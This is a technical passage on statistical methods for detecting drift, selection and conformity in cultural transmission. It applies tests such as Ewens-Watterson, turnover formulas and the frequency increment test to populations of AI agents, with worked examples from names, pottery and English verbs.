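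One remedy is to ask more questions. Suppose the agents debate forty separate questions, each with ten posts and three claims. Random copying should produce an 8-1-1 split on about eight of them. Under random copying, the chance of twenty or more such splits is about 1 in 77,000, provided that the agents copy each answer separately rather than copying all of another agent's answers together. Madsen similarly recommends taking many samples and looking at the distribution of their test results, because a single result is weak evidence.

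The Ewens-Watterson test can also fail when a sample contains too many variants. Kandler, Fogarty and Karsdorp (2023), in *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission*, simulated populations of 100,000 with a θ of 100. When members preferred rare variants, a sample of 100 most often contained 83 different variants. Only 17 items repeated a variant already in the sample, which left little room for an unusual distribution of counts, and the test could not detect the preference. With samples of 500 or more, it detected strong preferences for rare or common variants but often missed weak ones.

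### Counting copies over a longer period

The progeny distribution uses totals over a long period instead of a snapshot. For each number *k*, it gives the share of variants that appeared exactly *k* times, counting the original invention. The method pools time steps by design, though pooling makes the snapshot tests unreliable.

*Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (O'Dwyer and Kandler, 2017) derives the distribution that neutral copying should produce. In its model, each instance of a variant produces another at a rate *b* and disappears at a rate *d*. Because some new instances are inventions instead of copies, *d* is slightly higher than *b*, so every variant eventually dies out. Most die out quickly, and about half are never copied, but a few last long enough to collect hundreds of copies.

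The resulting curve at first follows a power law with exponent −3/2, meaning that the share of variants with *k* uses is proportional to *k*^(−3/2). A variant is therefore about an eighth as likely to have forty uses as ten. Beyond roughly (*b*/(*d* − *b*))² uses, the curve declines exponentially, so very large totals are rare. Bentley and colleagues had found power laws in simulations and fitted exponents that changed with the innovation rate and the population size. O'Dwyer and Kandler showed that the exponent is always −3/2 and that the innovation rate only changes where the exponential decline begins.

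The best estimate of *d*/*b* is the total number of uses divided by the difference between that total and the number of variants. For a log of 1,000 posts that make 40 different claims, the estimate is 1,000/(1,000 − 40) = 1.042. The innovation rate, measured per disappearance, is 1 − *b*/*d* = 40/1,000, or 4 percent. The cut-off lies near 24² = 576 uses. Neutral copying then predicts that about 20 of the 40 claims appear only once and about seven appear ten times or more. The analyst compares these predictions with the real counts.

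O'Dwyer and Kandler applied the method to every baby name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013. They estimated innovation rates of 5 percent for girls and 3 percent for boys, which put the cut-offs at very roughly 360 and 1,000 uses. The neutral curve fitted badly, predicting too many moderately common names and too few very common ones relative to the number of names given only once. A simulation with a bias against new names fitted better. In the best-fitting version, a new name was at a strong disadvantage until somebody copied it, then competed almost equally with other names. O'Dwyer and Kandler did not fit this model rigorously and present it as one possible explanation.

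They then repeated the analysis with incomplete data. When they removed all names with fewer than five uses over the seventy years, the rest looked neutral. When they instead removed names from each year in which they had fewer than five uses, the rest suggested a preference for new names. The same births supported three different conclusions, depending on which rare names, if any, were removed. Many registries publish only common names to protect privacy, so this problem is widespread. It is best to keep the complete data. An analyst who has only a list of common claims can simulate neutral copying, remove rare claims from the simulated data in the same way, and compare the results with the list. The analyst can also use the list to measure turnover, which requires only the most common claims.

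With AI agents, counting rare variants that don't exist is as misleading as missing real ones. If a sorting program mistakenly puts stray posts into groups of their own, the agents will appear biased against novelty. A sample of claims that appear only once is therefore worth checking by hand before anyone interprets the curve.

The method also needs many variants. O'Dwyer and Kandler treat each variant as if it rose and fell independently of the others, and they note that this approximation fails when a few variants dominate. A dispute between version 3 and version 4 is unsuitable because it has only two variants. Open-ended choices are better, such as the pieces agents used to build their names on the public wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied.

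### When different processes leave the same counts

Even complete data may fit several explanations, because different processes can leave the same pattern. Researchers call this equifinality. O'Dwyer and Kandler point out that the South Australian names would look much the same if parents had no dislike of novelty as such, but judged each new name on its content, found most of them unattractive and were indifferent among the rest.

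Madsen describes another source of equifinality, in which people follow different rules that cancel out. Suppose each agent asks three random others. When those three split two to one, half of the agents (conformists) always adopt the majority claim, and the other half (contrarians) adopt it only a third of the time. If 60 percent of the population hold claim A, the probability of adopting it is 64.8 percent for conformists and 55.2 percent for contrarians. The average is exactly 60 percent, as under random copying, and the rules also cancel out at every other starting share. The population's counts therefore behave almost exactly as if every agent copied at random, although none do. Only a record of what each agent saw and chose can separate the two groups.

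Studies of Neolithic pottery from the Merzbach valley reached conflicting conclusions, which shows how much the choice of method can matter. According to Billiard and Alvergne, the early studies did not test whether observed diversity differed from expected diversity by a statistically significant amount. All of them also assumed that the population had reached equilibrium.

### Populations that have not settled

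Populations of AI agents often start in a state that random copying would almost never produce. Suppose an operator divides twenty agents evenly among five answers, four agents to each. Given five answers, the Ewens formula gives this even split a probability of about 1 in 19,000, so both tests reject neutrality before any agent has copied anything.

The opposite start, in which all agents hold the same claim, is just as misleading. If 2,000 agents start this way with a θ of 1, the chance that two of them agree falls from 100 percent towards 50 percent, but it is still 95 percent after 100 rounds and 68 percent after 1,000. The time to settle is proportional to *N*/(1 + θ), so 20 agents with the same θ would need a hundredth as many rounds. Until the population settles, newly invented claims have had little time to spread, and the excess of rare claims can look like conformity.

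Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016), in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, used simulation to do without the assumption of equilibrium. They studied 5,804 Merzbach vessels with 36 types of decoration, from eight phases that together lasted about 180 years. Their method, approximate Bayesian computation, works as follows:

1. Draw an innovation rate, a strength of preference for rare or common motifs, and other unknowns from plausible ranges.
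2. Simulate potters who copy one another under those conditions, then sample the simulated pots as an excavation would.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated and real motif frequencies.
4. Repeat this ten million times and keep the 200 closest runs. Their settings are the ones that could have produced the data.

Crema and colleagues compared three versions of the model. One assumed equilibrium and a single rule of copying throughout. The runs that best matched the data suggested a preference for rare motifs, but the 95 percent interval for the strength of this preference included zero. A second version let the number of potters change and supported the preference more clearly. Several motifs kept spreading after they had become common, and neither of these versions could reproduce this, since a preference for rare motifs should have held them back.

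The third version also let the copying rule change from phase to phase. It suggested that potters first favoured rare motifs and later common ones, and all but three of the observed frequencies fell within its predicted ranges. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because this version has more freedom to fit the data and restarts from the observed frequencies at the beginning of each phase, so it never has to predict far ahead. The intervals for the separate phases are also wide. Crema and colleagues acknowledge that the successful motifs may have had an appeal of their own, which none of the three models included.

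The approach transfers well to AI agents because a log can record much of what archaeologists have to guess, such as the starting state, the number of agents and the time of each choice. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) warns that equilibrium predictions and data from a single moment can mislead when a culture is still changing, and suggests digital media as a source of better data.

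Lappo and Rosenberg offer a quicker remedy, a conditional version of Slatkin's test that treats everything before a chosen date as fixed and tests only the later choices. In the example with five answers, the analyst would take the starting counts of 4-4-4-4-4 as given. Under random copying, the probability that the next four posts all repeat the same answer is 5 × (4 × 5 × 6 × 7)/(20 × 21 × 22 × 23), or 2 percent. The method assumes that agents can copy any earlier post, so it suits an archive better than a chat that shows only recent messages.

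They applied this test to the popes' names in 200-year windows. Most windows fitted random copying or conformity, but 27 of the 34 windows that ended between 1223 and 1256 showed a preference for rare names. In those centuries, popes often revived names that only one or two distant predecessors had used. A single test of the whole list would have missed this episode. The innovation rate also changed. The whole list gives a θ of about 40, which implies a 13 percent chance that the next pope takes a new name, but no pope took one between 914 and 1978. The ordinary test uses only the final counts, so it cannot detect a thousand-year gap between new names.

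Another problem is that no pope is known to have changed his name before John II in 533, so the earlier counts mostly reflect birth names. A common birth name would recur among popes even if none of them copied another, much as a model's prior pull makes an answer recur among agents.

### Agents that copy from only part of the population

Random copying can also fail the tests when agents can see only some of the posts that the analyst counts. Kandler and colleagues studied this with simulated people who learn a variant at birth and keep it for life. Newcomers copied at random in both of two scenarios, but in one they could copy anyone alive, and in the other only those who had learned their variant one time step earlier.

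When newcomers could copy anyone, the Ewens-Watterson test wrongly rejected neutrality about 5 percent of the time, as it should. When they copied only the most recent learners, it wrongly rejected neutrality far more often, especially in large samples and when people lived long. If 2 percent of the population died in each time step, the effective population size was about 50,000 in the first scenario and 2,000 in the second. In the second scenario, older people kept variants that nobody could copy any more, which raised the number of variants in the sample. For that many variants, the formula predicts a more even split than the population had. The effect largely disappeared once newcomers could copy people from several age groups.

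The same problem arises with AI agents when a forum shows each agent only the latest posts but the analyst counts every post still on the site. Counting only the posts that the next agent could copy fixes this. In the simulations, the number of variants among the newest members did match that of an ordinary neutral population with the right effective size.

If nobody knows what the agents could see, a classifier trained on simulations can help a little. Kandler and colleagues simulated 10,000 populations with different lifespans, different limits on whom newcomers could copy, and either random copying or a preference for common or rare variants. They described each sample by thirteen measures of diversity, some more sensitive to rare variants than others, and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to detect biased copying. In the harder cases, it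 misclassified roughly 10 percent of neutral samples as biased, far fewer than the Ewens-Watterson test did. But when people lived long and newcomers copied only the youngest, it also classed most biased samples as neutral. Adding lifespan as an input hardly improved its accuracy, whereas adding whom newcomers could copy improved it substantially. For AI agents, an exposure log records this information.

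## Testing how claims rise, fall and replace one another

A count from a single moment cannot show whether a claim is becoming more or less common, so two further tests use data from several time steps. One measures turnover, which is how many variants enter the list of most common ones from one step to the next, and needs only those lists. The other, the frequency increment test, follows a single claim and checks whether its share moves in one direction more consistently than expected by chance.

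### How fast a top ten should change

When agents copy at random and sometimes invent, popular claims do not stay popular. Some drift down the list, and claims that began with a single agent take their places. Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007), in *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, simulated this for populations of 250 to 2,000. They found that the average turnover *z* in a list of the *y* most common variants is close to

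*z* = *y*√μ,

where μ is the innovation rate. If 4 percent of choices are inventions, √μ is 0.2, so a top ten gains two new entries per step and a top forty gains eight. The size of the population made no noticeable difference.

Real charts behave similarly. In 1967 the Billboard album chart in the United States grew from 150 to 200 places, and the number of new albums rose from about 8 to about 11 a week. Turnover in baby names and dog breeds was also roughly proportional to the length of the list. However, Bentley and colleagues had no separate measure of innovation for these data, so they inferred it from the turnover. With one sample per decade, this gave 6.7 percent for girls' names and 3.1 percent for boys' names. The data could therefore test whether turnover was proportional to list length, but not whether the model predicted the right amount of turnover.

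A complete log of AI agents' choices allows a stricter test, because an analyst can count new claims directly. If 4 percent of choices are new claims but only one claim enters the top ten every five rounds, something other than drift is keeping the leading claims there.

Before comparing such numbers, the analyst needs to know how each study counts. Bentley and colleagues count entries only. Evans and Giometto (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, add entries and exits, so two newcomers that displace two old claims give a turnover of four. They simulated the Wright-Fisher model, in which everyone copies at once, for about 6,000 combinations of settings, and fitted the formula

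*z* = 1.38 × μ^0.55 × *y*^0.86 × *N*^0.13,

where *N* is the number of agents. Half of this is the number of entries. With 4 percent innovation, a top ten gains 1.7 entries per round among 200 agents, 2.1 among 1,000 and 2.3 among 2,000. Bentley's rule gives two in every case, which is close enough for a rough check.

The formula holds only when *N*μ, the average number of inventions per round, is above about 0.15*y*. Below that, the population usually has fewer variants than the list has places, so every new variant gets onto the list. Twenty agents with 4 percent innovation therefore produce 0.8 entries per round in a top ten, rather than the two that Bentley's rule predicts. The formula is also less accurate for very large populations. In simulations with 100,000 to 144,000 members, it gave values around 20 percent too high, compared with 15 percent for Bentley's rule. A second fit, for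 lists much shorter than the population, came within about 6 percent.

Bentley's rule fails in the Moran model, in which agents change one at a time. Evans and Giometto found no simple power law there, except when innovation is so rare that the list has empty places. When agents edit a shared page one after another, the analyst should therefore simulate random copying with the actual number of agents, innovation rate and order of turns. Simulation also helps in the Wright-Fisher case, because the formulas give only the average turnover and the analyst needs to know how much turnover varies around it by chance.

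The simulation should also show agents the same information the real agents had. *A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour* (2013) compares several models with data on app popularity and reports that the order of the top ten never changed when the modelled users followed total popularity since the beginning. When they followed recent popularity, turnover was closer to the real figure. A forum that sorts posts by all-time votes could freeze its top ten in the same way, even if its agents would have copied at random from an unsorted page.

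### Comparing lists of different lengths

The innovation rate is often unknown, for example when a platform publishes only its most popular items. Acerbi and Bentley (2014), in *Biases in cultural transmission shape the turnover of popular traits*, avoid the problem by comparing lists of several lengths from the same data. They count the new items entering each list and fit the curve *z* = *a* × *y*^*b*. The innovation rate and the population size affect only *a*, while random copying should give a *b* of about 0.86, the exponent in Evans and Giometto's formula.

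A neutral top forty should therefore gain about 3.3 times as many entries as a top ten, since 4^0.86 = 3.3. If it gains six times as many, *b* is 1.29, and the leaders keep their places longer than they would under random copying. If it gains only twice as many, *b* is 0.5, and they lose their places sooner.

Acerbi and Bentley simulated three departures from random copying. When some agents kept their variant if it was in the current top ten and otherwise copied another agent, a form of conformity, *b* rose above 0.86. When agents instead abandoned variants in the top ten, *b* fell below 0.86. But *b* also rose when agents ignored popularity and switched only to variants that were more attractive in themselves. A high exponent could therefore come from either conformity or appeal. Acerbi's page on *transmission biases* lists another paper on this problem, *Conformity cannot be identified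 based on population-level signatures*.

A low exponent is also ambiguous. O'Dwyer and Kandler describe a preference for recently invented variants, as in fashion, which differs from a preference for rare ones. Either preference can push old favourites off a list, and the list omits the unsuccessful new variants that could help to distinguish the two preferences.

For American boys' names, *b* fell from 1.69 in 1880–1930 to 0.51 in 1960–2010. For girls' names, it fell from 0.81, which is consistent with random copying, to 0.56. Acerbi and Bentley conclude that parents have come to avoid popular names. They also studied weekly artist charts from groups of users on the music site Last.fm, where *b* averaged 1.06 in 30 groups devoted to a genre and 0.85 in 30 general groups. The standard deviation within each kind of group was about 0.2, so an exponent of 1.0 from a single forum would be weak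 evidence of either selection or drift.

The highest exponent, 1.88, came from colour words in twentieth-century books. But Acerbi and Bentley tracked a fixed set of 61 words, so no new words could enter. The neutral value of 0.86 depends on a steady supply of inventions, so it does not strictly apply to a closed set of words or to agents who choose from a fixed list of answers.

### Academic keywords and three centuries of English

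*Random drift versus selection in academic vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) compares fields of research by the turnover in their keywords. Bentley grouped all the papers that cited each of four influential works, two from physics and two from social science, and ranked each group's keywords every year. New words kept entering the top five in both social-science groups, but turnover almost stopped in both physics groups. He interpreted the steady turnover as drift and the near halt as selection for useful terms.

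The halt is good evidence against random copying because new keywords were still appearing often. In the papers that cited a 1999 article on scale-free networks, about 19 percent of keywords were new each year, and at that rate Bentley's rule predicts about two new entries a year in the top five. But the halt does not show that the words were useful. Papers that cite an article on networks will keep using the word "network" whether or not their authors copy one another. The ranking also counted "network" and "networks" as separate variants, and one rose as the other fell, which is a change in spelling habits more than in ideas.

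The social-science keywords do not fit drift perfectly either. Under random copying, the variance of a rare word's share from year to year, multiplied by the number of keywords and divided by the share, should be about 1. For the top five keywords in papers citing a 1998 article on social capital, this value averaged 2.3. These words fluctuated more than drift among that many independent choices would produce, so the effective population size may have been smaller than the number of keywords.

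In *Neutral evolution and turnover over centuries of English word popularity*, Ruck, Bentley and colleagues (2017) measured turnover among the most common words in English books each year from 1700 to 2000. In the top 500 and top 1,000, turnover fell by about 1.2 percent a year, which amounts to 70 percent per century, although they describe it as roughly a halving. Over the same period, the number of printed words grew exponentially. If writers had copied at random from the previous year's books, that growth should have raised turnover slightly. The exponent *b* was 1.26, which would indicate conformity or appeal under Acerbi and Bentley's method.

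Yet random copying could explain most of the pattern once Ruck and colleagues changed which books writers could copy from. In their modified model, a growing number of writers draw words at random from a canon that has accumulated since 1700. Old books remain available, so the leading words change slowly even though no writer prefers any word. This model matched the turnover in short lists and the way turnover rose with list length in 2000, but it did less well for the top 200. Adding strong conformity to the original model made the fit worse. Random copying from an accumulated canon can thus produce an exponent above 0.86 by itself. Agents that search an archive of all past posts might also replace their leading claims ever more slowly as the archive grows.

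### The frequency increment test

Turnover describes a whole list, but the question is often about one claim. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, developed the frequency increment test for a gene variant whose share rises or falls over time. Selection pushes the share in one direction, while drift moves it up as often as down, so under drift the average change should be close to zero.

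The changes are not directly comparable, because drift moves a share further when it is near one half and when more time has passed. If the share goes from *x*₁ at time *t*₁ to *x*₂ at time *t*₂, the test therefore uses the rescaled change

*Y* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / √(2*x*₁(1 − *x*₁)(*t*₂ − *t*₁)).

Under drift, the values of *Y* are roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a variance that depends only on the effective population size. The analyst doesn't need to know that size in advance, because the scatter of the values reflects it. An ordinary *t*-test compares the mean with the scatter. For *L* changes with mean *m* and standard deviation *S*, *t* = *m*/(*S*/√*L*), with *L* − 1 degrees of freedom. The test needs at least two changes, which take three time points to measure.

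Suppose that two claims both go from 10 to 35 percent of a population in four steps:

| | Steady rise | Uneven rise |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.22, 0.14, 0.30, 0.35 |
| Rescaled changes | 0.118, 0.099, 0.141, 0.110 | 0.283, −0.137, 0.326, 0.077 |
| Mean | 0.117 | 0.137 |
| Standard deviation | 0.018 | 0.212 |
| *t* | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| *p* | about 0.001 | about 0.29 |

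The test rejects drift for the steady rise but not for the uneven one, even though the uneven one has a slightly larger mean. Both claims give the same rough estimate of the strength of selection, because that estimate depends only on the first and last shares. The odds of holding the claim rose from 1:9 to 7:13, a factor of 1.48 per step. If selection caused the whole rise, each copy of the claim counted as much as 1.48 copies of a rival claim, so *s* was 0.48. The uneven series fluctuates too much to rule out an *s* of zero.

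A *p* of 0.001 from four changes calls for some caution. By chance alone, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. The rest of the evidence comes from how similar the changes are, and it depends on assuming a normal distribution, which nobody can check with four numbers. The series may also be too smooth. If 100 agents all copied afresh in each round, the rescaled changes should have a standard deviation of about 0.071, and one as low as 0.018 would occur only about 2 percent of the time. Perhaps most agents kept their old claim between steps, or the analyst used a running average, in which neighbouring points share data and the changes are no longer independent.

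The test misses selection that is too weak or too strong. In simulations with 10,000 members, Feder and colleagues found that it had substantial power when *Ns* was above about 10, but lost power when selection was very strong. A strongly favoured variant takes over between the first few observations, so later observations show no further change to measure. The test works best when the observation period is roughly as long as the variant needs to become dominant. Growing from 50 to 95 percent takes about 2.9/*s* rounds, or 290 rounds for an *s* of 0.01.

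Selection is hard to detect in small groups of agents. With twenty agents, *Ns* exceeds 10 only if *s* is above 0.5, and the favoured claim then goes from 50 to 95 percent in about six rounds. Pooling the changes from several runs of the same group helps. Feder and colleagues did this with competing yeast populations, and two time points were enough because they had at least three replicates.

Small samples reduce the test's power further. The false-positive rate was accurate with samples of 500 individuals per time point, but the test rejected drift too rarely with 100 or fewer. Feder and colleagues also applied the test to viruses that had adapted to heat, with samples of ten or fewer. It detected selection for only one mutation, although most were probably beneficial. A failure to reject drift is therefore weak evidence that drift caused the changes.

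### English verbs and the width of a bin

*Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) applied the test to English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". The study appeared in *Nature* in 2017 with Newberry as first author. It used 704,081 past-tense uses of 36 verbs from American texts published between 1810 and 2009. The test rejected drift for six verbs at the 5 percent level. Four of these were moving towards the irregular form ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"), contrary to the usual view that verbs become more regular.

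With 36 tests at the 5 percent level, drift alone would produce about 1.8 rejections, so perhaps 30 percent of the six rejections are false. At a looser level of 20 percent, the test flagged 16 verbs, of which about seven, or 45 percent, could be false positives. Testing hundreds of claims on a forum will create the same problem. It gets worse if the analyst tests only claims that have visibly risen, because that favours claims that rose by chance.

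Ahern and colleagues also studied how "You asked not" became "You did not ask". The test rejected drift for "do" in negative statements and commands, but not in questions. They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that selection then spread it to other sentences. This is possible, but failing to reject drift is weak evidence for it, especially since they had only 513 negative questions, compared with 11,286 negative statements.

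A verb may not appear often enough in one year to give a reliable share, so researchers combine years into bins. Ahern and colleagues gave each verb a number of bins equal to the natural logarithm of its number of uses, rounded up. The past tense of "light" occurs 8,869 times, so it gets ten bins. The first covers 1810 to 1863, and the last only 1994 to 2009.

Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of binning the same texts. With most binnings, the test found selection in three to seven verbs, which agrees with the original count, but the set of verbs changed from one binning to the next. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection under most of the binnings, and "sneak" never did when all bins covered the same number of years. The general conclusion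 that drift could explain most of the changes still held, but the results for individual verbs were much less secure.

Wide bins can hide a rapid change. With ten-year bins, the regular form "burned" rises from 36 to 62 to 82 percent over the first three bins, which looks like strong selection. The original analysis used a wider first bin, which is already at 86 percent, so the rise doesn't appear.

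Binning can also create an apparent trend. If an analyst averages the rounds in pairs, the change between rounds 3 and 4 affects both the difference between the first and second bins and the difference between the second and third. Neighbouring differences therefore tend to point the same way, even under pure drift, and the *t*-test treats this as evidence of a consistent trend. With wide bins, the correlation between neighbouring differences approaches one quarter, which raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 11 percent if there are many bins. Karjus and colleagues also saw false positives rise when they binned simulated drift.

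When selection was strong, the test could make the opposite error and miss it. In simulations of 200 rounds where the favoured form started at 5 percent, the test worked well at an *s* of 0.04 with every binning. With ten bins, it missed selection in more than 10 percent of cases at an *s* of 0.07 and in more than 90 percent at 0.1.

Rare variants cause a different problem, because the rescaled change is undefined when a share is exactly 0 or 1. Ahern and colleagues added one to both counts in any bin where one form was missing. "Telled", a rare alternative to "told", appeared at most once in each of the last nine of its twelve bins, and the adjustment turned each zero into a one. Its share in those bins varied mainly with the number of uses of "told", yet the verb was still among the 16 possible cases of selection.

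Karjus and colleagues recommend having at least about 100 uses in each bin, choosing a series that covers the whole change, and reporting the results for several ways of binning the data. They also advise checking whether the rescaled changes are roughly normal, which was true in only 63 percent of their 466 tests.

### Later methods and changes in selection

In 2020, Karsdorp and others instead trained a neural network on simulated series, some with drift alone and some with selection, and used it to classify real ones. *Detecting directional forces in the evolution of grammar* (2021) uses this classifier to study how "have" replaced "be" in English perfect tenses. The network can be trained on series binned the same way as the real data, but its score is not a probability and it does not estimate *s*. The training simulations also used a population size of 1,000, whereas Newberry and colleagues'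 estimates for the verbs ranged from about 80 to 22,500.

Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, kept the Wright-Fisher model but replaced the normal distribution with one that gives separate probabilities to a variant disappearing and to it taking over completely, and uses a flexible curve for the shares in between. They found the values of *N* and *s* that made the data most probable, then did the same with *s* fixed at zero. To see whether selection improved the fit by more than chance would, they repeated the comparison on 1,000 series simulated with drift alone.

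Guerrero Montero and colleagues tested the same 36 verbs with bins of 10, 20 and 40 years. The frequency increment test gave unreliable results in 28 percent of cases because the changes were not normally distributed, a problem that the new method avoids. Ten verbs showed selection consistently, but only three of Ahern and colleagues' original six ("wake", "light" and "smell") were among them. "Burn" and "spill", which Ahern and colleagues had singled out as compatible with drift, now appeared to be under selection for the regular form. Bin width still affected many results. Guerrero Montero and colleagues attribute this to the data, since some changes are hard to classify.

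To look for a cause, they compared groups of verbs. Adding "-ed" to a verb that ends in "d" or "t" repeats a similar sound, as in "betted", so speakers may prefer the irregular "bet". Of 19 such verbs, nine showed consistent selection for the irregular form, compared with seven of 34 other verbs (*p* = 0.03). The same design could be used with AI agents by comparing claims that share a feature, such as a vivid story, with claims that lack it.

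The method can also find when selection changed. It fits one pair of values for *N* and *s* before some date and another pair after it, and chooses the date that fits best. Guerrero Montero and colleagues tried this on Spanish spellings that the Royal Spanish Academy had reformed, with the data grouped into five-year bins. Without being given the reform dates, the method placed the main change within 12 years of the reform in all five groups of words. But in two groups the old spelling was already disappearing fast before the reform, so a date that matches an intervention does not prove that the intervention started the trend.

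### Steady rises that copying does not explain

Rejecting drift means that something pushed the claim, but the push need not come from agents who prefer it when they copy. Here are three invented series in which nobody prefers the claim to its rivals when copying:

| Cause | Shares | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior pull | 0.10, 0.22, 0.32, 0.40, 0.46 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| Gradual model update | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 31 | below 0.001 |
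| Overnight model update | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.90, 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.39 |

The first series uses the earlier example of prior pull, in which agents switch unprompted to version 4 with probability 0.03 per round and back to version 3 with probability 0.01. It lists the expected share of agents holding version 4 every five rounds, starting from 10 percent. The share rises fastest at the beginning and slows as it nears its long-run average of 75 percent. With a preference in copying, the share would instead rise slowly while the claim is rare and fastest near 50 percent. The two shapes may be distinguishable in a long series but rarely are with only five points.

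In the second series, the agents never read one another. The old model names version 4 in 30 percent of its answers and the new one in 90 percent, and the operator moves a quarter of the agents to the new model at each step. By the *t*-test, this series shows the most convincing rise of the three. Calculating the share separately for each model would reveal the cause, since the shares would stay flat at 30 and 90 percent. A new line in the agents' instructions would produce the same kind of rise if it reached them in stages.

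If the same shift happens overnight because the operator updates every agent, the *t*-test does not reject drift. One huge change among three tiny ones inflates the scatter, so the jump could pass for chance. A method for detecting change points suits this case better. An analyst should also compare the date of the jump with the recorded dates of model updates, prompt changes and changes in how the platform ranks posts.

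### Choosing the time step for AI agents

Opportunities to copy are a better unit of time than days. Moltbook's change from six check-ins a day to 48, for example, would make the variance of drift over a day eight times as large and the typical daily change 2.8 times as large. An analyst who counts in days would see claims become more volatile and might suspect a new cause. Counting in check-ins lets the square root in the rescaled change correct for the difference.

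For the turnover formulas, one step should be a round in which every agent makes a choice. More claims can enter the list during a longer step, so innovation rates inferred from weekly and daily lists are not comparable. The analyst also needs to use the same time unit when comparing the strength of selection on two claims. Guerrero Montero and colleagues show that the estimates of *s* and 1/*N* both grow in proportion to the time step, so a claim with an *s* of 0.001 per check-in has an *s* of about 0.048 per day at 48 check-ins a day.

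With a complete log, an analyst can replace bins with snapshots of every active agent's latest claim, taken at fixed times. Snapshots do not average over several rounds, so they avoid the false consistency that bins create. They should exclude agents that have stopped posting, or those agents' old claims will stay in the count.

If the log is only a sample, each time point needs enough choices to estimate a claim's share reliably. Suppose a claim takes 60 check-ins to go from rare to dominant, and the sample contains 40 relevant choices per check-in. Steps of three check-ins give 20 time points with 120 choices each. Steps of 20 check-ins would give more precise shares but only three points, the minimum for the test. It is best to fix the step length before looking at the curves, then repeat the test with steps half and twice as long, and call the result fragile if it changes.

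## Measuring whether agents follow the majority

Counts of claims show what a population did, but not how each agent chose. If the log also records which messages each agent saw, an analyst can test for conformity directly by comparing a claim's share of those messages with the probability that the agent adopts it.

### The adoption curve

Let *r* be the share of visible messages that make a claim. Under random copying, an agent adopts the claim with probability *r*, so a graph of adoption against share is a straight line. Conformity bends the line into an S, because agents adopt a minority claim less often than its share would predict and a majority claim more often. For two competing claims, a common formula for the curve is

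*P* = *r*^*D* / (*r*^*D* + (1 − *r*)^*D*).

When *D* is 1, the formula gives *P* = *r*, which is neutral copying. Values above 1 mean conformity. At 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and below 0 it favours the minority. If six of ten messages name version 4 and *D* is 2, the agent names version 4 with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

| *D* | 60% in view | 75% in view | 90% in view |
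|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 84% | 99% | nearly 100% |

An agent that asks three random others and goes with the majority has a *D* of about 1.5. The letter has a different meaning in an older formula by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, *r* + *Dr*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1), where neutral copying has a *D* of 0 and the agent that asks three others has a *D* of 1.

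### Estimating *D* from first choices

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If the agent sees six messages naming version 4 and four naming version 3, the message odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5. The odds that the agent adopts version 4 are 1.5 to the power *D*, so *D* is the logarithm of the adoption odds divided by the logarithm of the message odds.

Suppose 100 new agents each see six messages for version 4 and four for version 3, and 69 of them name version 4 in their first post. The estimate of *D* is ln(69/31)/ln(6/4) = 0.80/0.41, or about 2. The 95 percent interval is 0.9 to 3.0, which includes the neutral value of 1, so these agents may be copying neutrally. If the agents had seen a 75 percent majority and 90 of them had followed it, the estimate would also be 2, but the interval would be 1.4 to 2.6. The 75 percent majority gives a clearer test because the results expected from neutral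 copying and from a *D* of 2 differ by 15 percentage points, compared with nine at 60 percent. When agents see different shares, logistic regression combines their choices into one estimate.

An analyst who ignores the agents' own leanings can get *D* badly wrong. Suppose agents copy neutrally except that each message for version 4 counts double, perhaps because their training data favoured that answer. With six messages for version 4 and four for version 3, they name version 4 with probability 12/16, or 75 percent, which looks like a *D* of 2.7. With the numbers reversed, they name it with probability 8/14, or 57 percent, which looks like a preference for the minority. Using both cases, the analyst can fit the logarithm of the adoption odds as *a* + *D* ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *a* is the lean towards version 4, and find that *D* is 1. The analyst cannot separate *a* from *D* if the favoured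 claim was in the majority throughout the log.

Habits can also hide conformity. Suppose agents ignore the messages half of the time and pick an answer at random, and otherwise follow the formula with a *D* of 2. When 60 percent of the messages name version 4, the agents name it 59.6 percent of the time, almost exactly as neutral copiers would. When 90 percent name it, they do so only 74 percent of the time. The best evidence comes from agents that saw a unanimous page. For any positive *D*, the formula predicts that they all go along, but here a quarter of them give the other answer. To account for this, the analyst can fit

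*P* = (1 − *g*)*h* + *g* × *r*^*D* / (*r*^*D* + (1 − *r*)^*D*),

where *g* is the probability that the agent uses the messages at all and *h* is the probability that it names version 4 when it doesn't. Asking the same agents alone gives a separate estimate of *h*. If the population mixes several models, each needs its own values.

### Does an S-shaped curve show conformity?

Researchers who study animals rarely know what each individual saw, so many plot the rate of adoption against a behaviour's share in the whole group and take an S-shaped curve as evidence of conformity. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) challenged this practice in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*. They simulated 100 individuals with two variants under ten copying rules, with 1,000 runs per rule. The two conformist rules produced an S-shaped curve, but so did two rules without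 conformity. Results from the other six fitted a straight line better.

In one of these, everyone copied at random from the same five leaders. A group of five drifts to unanimity quickly, and the rest of the population follows. Suppose four of the five leaders hold A while only 60 of the 100 individuals in the whole population do. Individuals who copy a random leader adopt A 80 percent of the time. An analyst who compares this with the population's 60 percent would estimate a *D* of 3.4, although nobody favours the majority.

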